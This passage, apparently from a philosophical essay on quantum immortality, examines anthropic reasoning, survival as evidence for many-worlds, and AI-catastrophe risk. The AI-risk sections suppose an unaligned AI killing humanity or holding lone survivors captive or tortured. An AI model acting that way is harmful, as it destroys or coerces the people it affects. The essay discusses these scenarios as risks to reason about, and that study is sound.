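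O'Brien therefore restricts the argument to cases without delay and questions whether there is always a definite fact about the delay. O'Brien's example is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space forms at random, expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches before anyone can see it coming. Suppose such a bubble formed five billion light-years away and is about to arrive. The people in its path have been in a doomed branch for billions of years if the whole universe splits at once, but they have not yet split if splitting spreads no faster than light. Like Sebens and Carroll, O'Brien thinks there may be no fact about which description is right. But a gun or a box of poison always involves some delay, so the restriction excludes nearly every case a person could actually face.

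The derivation remains controversial. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that its axioms misdescribe people who care about several branches at once, such as a student who wants to study both physics and history full-time and uses a quantum coin to do one in each branch. O'Brien finds it implausible that the arrangement would satisfy the student, since each successor still misses one subject. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that no derivation of the Born rule within many-worlds can succeed. If they are right, mortalists lose one argument, but immortalists also lose any justification for the weights they give to different survivors.

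### The vacuum-decay story

Since O'Brien finds no objective basis for choosing between the two views, he asks which people could live with. In his story, a new kind of fusion reactor supplies almost all of humanity's energy. After more than twenty years, physicists discover that the reactors should be causing vacuum decay so often that everyone should expect to be destroyed within five minutes. No one can find a mistake in the theory. Scientists eventually agree that many-worlds is true and that the reactors have been destroying humanity in almost every branch all along.

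The mortalists are terrified at first, but nothing happens, and their terror fades over the decades. Some want to shut the reactors down immediately, which would cause famine and war. Others prefer a gradual phase-out, although this makes little sense if the danger is as great as they believe. The reactors keep running, and a generation grows up expecting to survive. O'Brien concludes that immortalism is the more livable view and better reflects what people care about.

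However, everyone in the story is a survivor. Twenty years contain about 2.1 million five-minute periods. If half of the measure survived each period, the people in the story would have about 1 part in 10^633,000 of the measure that humanity had when the reactors started. A mortalist would have predicted at the start that this tiny remainder would contain calm people with a good safety record. Survivors of a long run of classical roulette would also lose their fear, and no one would take this as a sign that the game had been harmless.

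O'Brien anticipates the objection that the survivors are freak observers with misleading evidence. He replies that if no attitude is objectively correct, there is nothing for them to be misled about, so their attitudes can count as a "revealed preference". But preferences found only among survivors reveal little about what people want before they take a risk. The survivors' failure to shut down the reactors also reveals little, because O'Brien has made a shutdown catastrophic. The story therefore supports a claim about how survivors would feel, and perhaps the claim that they would find mortalism hard to live by, but it does not show that the loss of the other branches was unimportant.

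A modified version would be a better test. Suppose people knew all the relevant physics and could buy a safe reactor for slightly more money before the dangerous one was built. Mortalists would pay the difference, while consistent and self-interested immortalists would not. People's answers would show what they value, but someone who thinks values can be mistaken would still want an argument.

### Whether survival is evidence for many-worlds

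In his 2004 paper, Papineau also rejected the retrospective claim that surviving quantum roulette confirms many-worlds. As O'Brien sets out the argument, measuring a particle and getting A does not confirm many-worlds, because the theory guarantees that some successor gets A, but not that this particular person does. Similarly, a survivor of quantum roulette knows "I am the survivor", not just that someone survived, and many-worlds makes this no more likely than a collapse theory does.

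O'Brien objects that the two cases differ. In the ordinary measurement someone also sees B, so finding out that one is the observer of A is informative. After instant death there is no other observer, so "I am the survivor" is true of anyone who can think it. O'Brien argues that to make it informative, Papineau needs something like David Lewis's account of identity, on which two people with exactly similar pasts existed from the start and the survivor finds out which of the two they were. Carroll explicitly rejects any such hidden essence of a person, and O'Brien thinks Papineau would probably reject it too.

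Mallah reached Papineau's conclusion without relying on personal identity. Suppose that 200 people in a population of 10 billion play one round at even odds. If there is one world, about 100 of them survive, so the probability of being one of these survivors is about 100 in 10 billion. If many-worlds is true, half of the players' measure remains, and the probability is again about 100 in 10 billion. Survivors should therefore not change their minds about either theory. The proportion stays the same under both theories however many rounds are played, even after ten, when the expected number of survivors is about 0.2.

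The result depends on treating oneself as a random member of the whole population, including people who never played. In Tegmark's calculation, the player instead knows in advance that they will play and asks how likely each theory made their survival. The quantum state does not determine which comparison is right. That requires a general rule about how to use one's own existence as evidence, and philosophers have debated such rules mostly in connection with a larger question.

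That question is why the constants of physics seem fine-tuned for life. One popular answer is that there are many universes with different constants, and observers can only find themselves in one that permits life. The philosopher Roger White objected that the existence of many other universes does not make it more likely that this one permits life. O'Brien points out that Papineau's argument has the same structure, with "I" in place of "this universe", and concludes that either both arguments are sound or neither is. This would be awkward for Wallace, Carroll and Papineau, who have all shown sympathy for explaining fine-tuning by many universes. Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, extends this kind of explanation to many-worlds itself. He argues that if life is very unlikely in any single history, its existence favours theories with many histories.

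Papineau could answer that roulette players exist before the game, while the inhabitants of a universe do not exist before its constants are set. O'Brien replies that this again assumes a strong notion of personal identity. But Mallah's position suggests that a mortalist can accept the fine-tuning argument and reject the roulette argument, provided that they also accept his way of counting observers. He accepts the many-universe explanation of fine-tuning because a single universe would probably have had no observers at all. In the roulette example, there are billions of observers whichever theory is true.

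Even on Tegmark's reasoning, a survivor would have to rule out the simpler explanation that the gun does not work. Suppose the player initially gave this a 1% chance. If a working gun gives ten survivals a probability of 1 in 1,024, the player should then be about 91% confident that the gun is broken. The immortalist reading of many-worlds makes survival certain, but so does a broken gun, so the survivals cannot favour one over the other. Inspecting the gun would help, and the physicists in O'Brien's story similarly spend a long time looking for an error in their theory.

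Mallah also argued that everyone already has evidence against immortality. If people lived forever from their own point of view, nearly all of their experience would take place at ages far beyond a normal human lifespan, so finding oneself at forty would be surprising. Immortalists reply that an immortal person has to be forty at some time, and would then wrongly conclude that they were mortal. Mallah accepts this but considers such moments a negligible share of the total. Many-worlds without renormalisation avoids the problem because very old successors have a tiny measure. The argument treats the present moment as a random sample from a whole life, much as the example of the 200 players treats a survivor as a random sample from the population. An immortalist who rejects that kind of sampling can therefore consistently reject both.

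## Does many-worlds make an AI catastrophe survivable for the observer?

Some people who think advanced AI will probably destroy humanity also believe in quantum immortality. Turchin and Miller (2025) asked how such a person should expect to explain their own survival. If they are alive afterwards, as they expect to be, either the danger was smaller than they thought or humanity was extremely lucky. Turchin and Miller concluded that someone who holds both beliefs must reject or go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning, the usual method of revising degrees of belief in light of evidence.

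### A digit of π and seven coins

Miller and Turchin's *Quantum Immortality*, an online version of the argument, begins with a thought experiment. Before going to sleep, a player guesses the tenth digit of π, which they do not know. During the night, someone flips seven coins, and quantum events determine how they land. The player survives if the guess is right or if all seven coins land heads, and otherwise dies in their sleep.

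The player has a credence, or degree of belief, of 1/10 that the guessed digit is right. This number describes the player's uncertainty rather than a share of the measure, because the digit is the same in every branch. A right guess therefore saves the player in all branches. After a wrong guess, the player survives only in the branches where all seven coins land heads, which have 1/128 of the measure.

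| | Guess is right | Guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 1/10 | 9/10 |
| Measure in which the player survives | 1 | 1/128 |
| Credence times measure | 0.1 | 0.9/128 ≈ 0.007 |

The expected surviving measure is the sum of the bottom row, about 10.7%. Dividing 0.1 by this sum gives the probability that a survivor guessed right, about 93.4%. One commenter on the post noted that repeated trials would confirm both the original 10% and the 93.4%. If 1,280 people play with different digits, about 128 guess right and live. About 9 of the 1,152 who guess wrong also live, so about 128 of the 137 survivors guessed right.

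The puzzle arises because an immortalist is certain of waking up and knows that, on waking, they will be 93.4% sure of their guess. It seems they should be 93.4% sure already, and could learn a digit of π by going to bed. Miller and Turchin call this nonsensical.

A mortalist doesn't have this problem, because waking up gives them new information. Before going to sleep, they give waking up a probability of 10.7%, and 93.4% of 10.7% is 10%, their original credence in the guess. Their credence rises to 93.4% only after they survive, so that figure gives the player no reason to trust the guess beforehand.

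Miller and Turchin consider a possible reply from the immortalist, who could follow each path forward from the evening. Because of the coins, the player expects to wake up even if the guess is wrong. Waking up is then certain either way, so it provides no evidence and the survivor should stay at 10%. Miller and Turchin call this path-dependent identity and contrast it with a state-dependent view, which compares all the survivors in the morning, whatever their history, and gives 93.4%.

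One worry about path-dependence was that it makes probabilities depend on a hidden history. If a machine makes several copies of a person at once, each copy has an equal share of the probability, but if it makes each copy from the previous one, the last has a much smaller share, even though the copies are identical. A commenter replied that probability always works this way. If a coin toss decides whether someone draws from a bag with one red ball or a bag with 1,000 blue ones, the probability of drawing red is one half, although only one of the 1,001 balls is red.

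The commenter is right that history can matter, but the path-dependent view has a worse problem. If all 137 survivors remained 90% sure that they had guessed wrong and bet accordingly, 128 of them would lose. The immortalist can therefore avoid predicting π only by giving survivors a credence that would make most of them lose their bets.

In the AI version, the person assigns a 10% chance to being wrong about the danger, which quantum luck cannot influence, and a 1/128 chance to a lucky escape if they are right. Miller and Turchin thought the answer could matter to investors, because if the danger is real and humanity escapes by luck, AI will probably have become very powerful and shares in a company like Microsoft will have done well. But this decision requires only Bayesian reasoning. An investor who weights outcomes by measure gains nothing from the branches in which they are dead, and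 the remaining weight is 93.4% on the danger having been small and 6.6% on a lucky escape. The investor can safely consider only the branches in which they survive, because buying shares does not affect whether they survive.

### The future anthropic shadow

Miller and Turchin disliked both giving up on such estimates and accepting that one can predict π. They suggested taking seriously a third option, which they call the "future anthropic shadow". An anthropic shadow is usually a tendency to underestimate past dangers because no one is left to observe the places where they were fatal. In the new version, a person who is going to survive a future catastrophe may already see events that will help them survive it.

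Their example is a war over Taiwan, which could destroy important chip factories and slow AI development. If a slowdown helps people survive, survivors will be more likely than others to have lived through such a war. Turchin, who wrote most of this part, suggested that people today might therefore observe an increased risk of war.

A calculation shows the error. Suppose the war breaks out in branches with 10% of the measure, and people later survive AI in half of that measure but in only 5% of the rest. Survivors who remember a war have a measure of 0.05, and those who do not have 0.045, so about 53% of survivors remember a war. But a person should expect the war with probability 10%, because they are alive both in the branches where it starts and in those where it does not. Renormalisation gives the same answer, because the person is still alive in every branch at that time and no branches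 are dropped.

To get a higher figure, Turchin would have to apply probabilities to whole lives instead of moments, so that lives with a longer future count for more from the start. He considered this but conceded that it is "still not clear how the measure will move back in time". Neither the Schrödinger equation nor Vaidman's Probability Postulate includes a mechanism for this.

One commenter thought that ordinary Bayesian reasoning could account for the shadow without a special theory. If a genie truthfully tells someone that they will become immortal, they should consider a war over Taiwan more likely, and the commenter thought that learning that quantum immortality is true should have the same effect. However, the genie's statement is informative because the genie could have said that they would not become immortal. If many-worlds guarantees a survivor somewhere whether or not there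 is a war, the guarantee is not evidence of a war.

Another commenter objected that death is not special, since a person who has never been given a fedora could just as consistently claim that they only experience branches without fedoras. The reply was that many-worlds implies that some successor survives but has no similar connection to fedoras. This is a reasonable answer if the claim is only that a survivor exists. But the shadow also requires survival to affect what people see beforehand, and the fedora comparison is a fair objection to that claim.

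The same commenter argued that a suspiciously long run of lucky escapes would support any hypothesis in which something protects observers, such as helpful aliens, and not quantum immortality in particular. Others debated whether people should care about branches in proportion to their measure. A defender of quantum immortality replied that the main question was "whether agent should treat his declining measure as a partial death".

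### Credence and measure in AI risk

Estimates of the risk from AI are usually credences. For example, *AI Survival Stories* (2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive and uses the classification to estimate P(doom), the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Such an estimate does not determine what share of branches contains survivors.

In comments quoted in Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that giving humanity a 20% chance of survival is not the same as thinking that it survives in 20% of branches. He guessed that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined", so that nearly all branches from the present end the same way, though people do not know which. He gave the example of humanity needing 75 even-odds quantum coincidences to succeed, which would happen in about 1 part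 in 4 × 10²² of the measure.

Two people can therefore both give humanity a 20% chance and disagree completely about the branches.

| What decides the outcome | Measure with survivors | Expected surviving measure |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum chance from now on | 20%, for certain | 20% |
| A fact common to all branches | Nearly 100% (credence 20%) or nearly none (credence 80%) | About 20% |

One such common fact could be how hard it is to align an AI system, that is, to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. People's mistakes may also be common to the branches. The blog post *Even if we lose, we win* describes a case in which humanity gives itself a 10% chance of solving alignment, but people in almost all timelines are drawn to the same bad plans. They would then succeed in far fewer than 10% of timelines. If alignment fails for reasons like these, almost no branches would have survivors.

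Matolcsi did not believe the chance of success was as low as in Soares's illustration. He also asked why we should count branches from the present instead of from 200 years ago, which would give small differences much longer to grow. The earlier date may suit his own argument, which is about whether people in luckier branches could bargain for those in unlucky ones. But it does not help someone worried about their own survival, because branches that split off 200 years ago do not contain successors of anyone alive today.

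Vaidman formulated the Behavior Principle for people facing quantum measurements, so applying it to AI is an inference. The principle also has to be extended, because someone who does not know which common facts hold must weight the surviving measure by their credence in each possibility. With this weighting, the two rows of the table are equally good. Many-worlds changes how the survivors may be distributed, but a 20% chance of survival is still worth about as much as it would be in a single world.

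### What a lone survivor would find

An immortalist may still take comfort that the surviving measure is not zero even in Soares's illustration, and that other accidents could save one person after humanity has lost. In his 2018 article, Turchin described quantum immortality as a last chance to survive a global catastrophe. He called it "plan D", after three other plans: living long enough to benefit from a friendly AI, being frozen after death, and having a future AI reconstruct one's mind from records.

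An AI catastrophe, however, fits Tegmark's three conditions poorly. It need not have a quantum trigger, it could take days or years, and it could leave many people injured or captive. Even someone who accepts quantum immortality therefore cannot ignore all the branches where the catastrophe happens.

In October 2025, Turchin considered what would happen if an AI killed everyone else. The survivor might live in the ruins because the AI had stopped or had failed to kill them. The AI might keep them as a hostage, for experiments or for some future bargain with aliens, or keep many people alive to torture them. Better possibilities included rescue by aliens, waking from a simulation and merging with the AI. Turchin expected the survivor to see the catastrophe begin and many people die, and probably to be badly injured. Perhaps half of humanity would survive at first, since a larger group of survivors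 is more likely to include any given person, but their number might then fall quickly.

As with ordinary accidents, renormalisation makes the bad possibilities more important. Suppose that humanity solves alignment only in Soares's 1 part in 4 × 10²² of the measure, but that the AI keeps the observer captive in one millionth of the measure. Captive successors then have about 4 × 10¹⁶ times the measure of successors in worlds where alignment was solved. An immortalist who knew these figures should be practically certain of captivity. A mortalist would mostly expect to die, which might well be better than captivity.

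Turchin noted that this prediction depends on path-dependent identity. On the state-dependent view, most successors who remember being this person live in worlds where AI was never very dangerous, just as most survivors of the π game guessed right. That would be more reassuring, but the same reasoning implies that a player can learn a digit of π by going to bed. Expecting to survive does not reduce the danger if it is large in every branch.

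### Letting quantum randomness choose a policy

Even if the outcome depends on facts common to all branches, people could make the branches differ by using a quantum random number to choose between policies. Nuño Sempere proposed this in *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* (2022), giving the example of whether the foundation Open Philanthropy should invest in OpenAI. If each of two branches has an independent 50% chance of extinction, at least one survives with probability 75%, compared with 50% if they share a fate. Sempere said that this does not increase the overall surviving measure or anyone's chance of survival within a branch. He also thought the decision had to be a major one, because choosing the colour of a house this way would split the world but leave the risk the same in both branches.

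Suppose exactly one of two policies for controlling AI works, and no one has any idea which. The table shows the share of the measure in which humanity survives, assuming a direct choice is the same in every branch.

| | If policy A works | If policy B works | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Choose B | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Toss a quantum coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The quantum coin guarantees survivors in branches that make up half of the measure, but someone who cares about branches in proportion to their measure should be indifferent between the three options. Vaidman's forced choice between classical and quantum roulette produces the same kind of tie, and people can break this one in the same way. They can toss the coin if they most want humanity to continue somewhere, or choose a policy directly if they most want to avoid any catastrophe.

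*Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* gives a reason to break the tie in favour of the coin. In its example, a trolley is about to run over a person in each of ten universes. One button has a 10% chance of stopping every trolley, and another uses quantum randomness to stop exactly one. Each button saves one life in expectation. But if people could travel between universes, the survivor might be a surgeon who could revive the other nine, so the quantum button would be worth 1 + 9p, where p is the probability that such travel is possible. The arithmetic is correct, but decoherence keeps the branches of ordinary many-worlds apart, so there is little reason to set p noticeably above zero.

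In practice people usually have some idea of which policy is better, and then using a fair quantum coin lowers the expected surviving measure. If policy A has a 60% chance of being the right one, choosing it gives an expected surviving measure of 0.6, while the coin gives 0.5. A heavily weighted coin that chooses B in just 1% of the measure lowers the expected figure only from 0.6 to 0.598, and ensures that at least 1% survives whichever policy works. Someone who cares strictly in proportion to measure should still refuse even this slight reduction.

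Sempere later added a note saying he was less excited about the idea. He quoted a comment that there are so many branches that one more split is astronomically unlikely to decide whether any survive. He also quoted a suggestion that quantum noise affects how parents' DNA recombines, and so which people are born, which would make societies diverge within centuries anyway. These are good objections if the aim is at least one surviving branch, because one almost certainly exists already. The coin can still turn a tiny guaranteed share of the measure into a substantial one, which matters to people who would rather be sure of saving half of the measure than have an even chance of saving all or none of it. The Behavior Principle does not support this preference about risk.

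Self-interested immortalists have a much stronger reason to use quantum randomness. Suppose they can choose between a policy with a 90% chance of saving everyone in every branch and a quantum lottery that is certain to save everyone in 1% of the measure, with sudden death in the rest. They should prefer the lottery because nearly all of their surviving successors would be safe, whereas the policy leaves them a 10% chance of ending up as one of Turchin's lone survivors. Someone who cares in proportion to measure would consider the policy 90 times as good.
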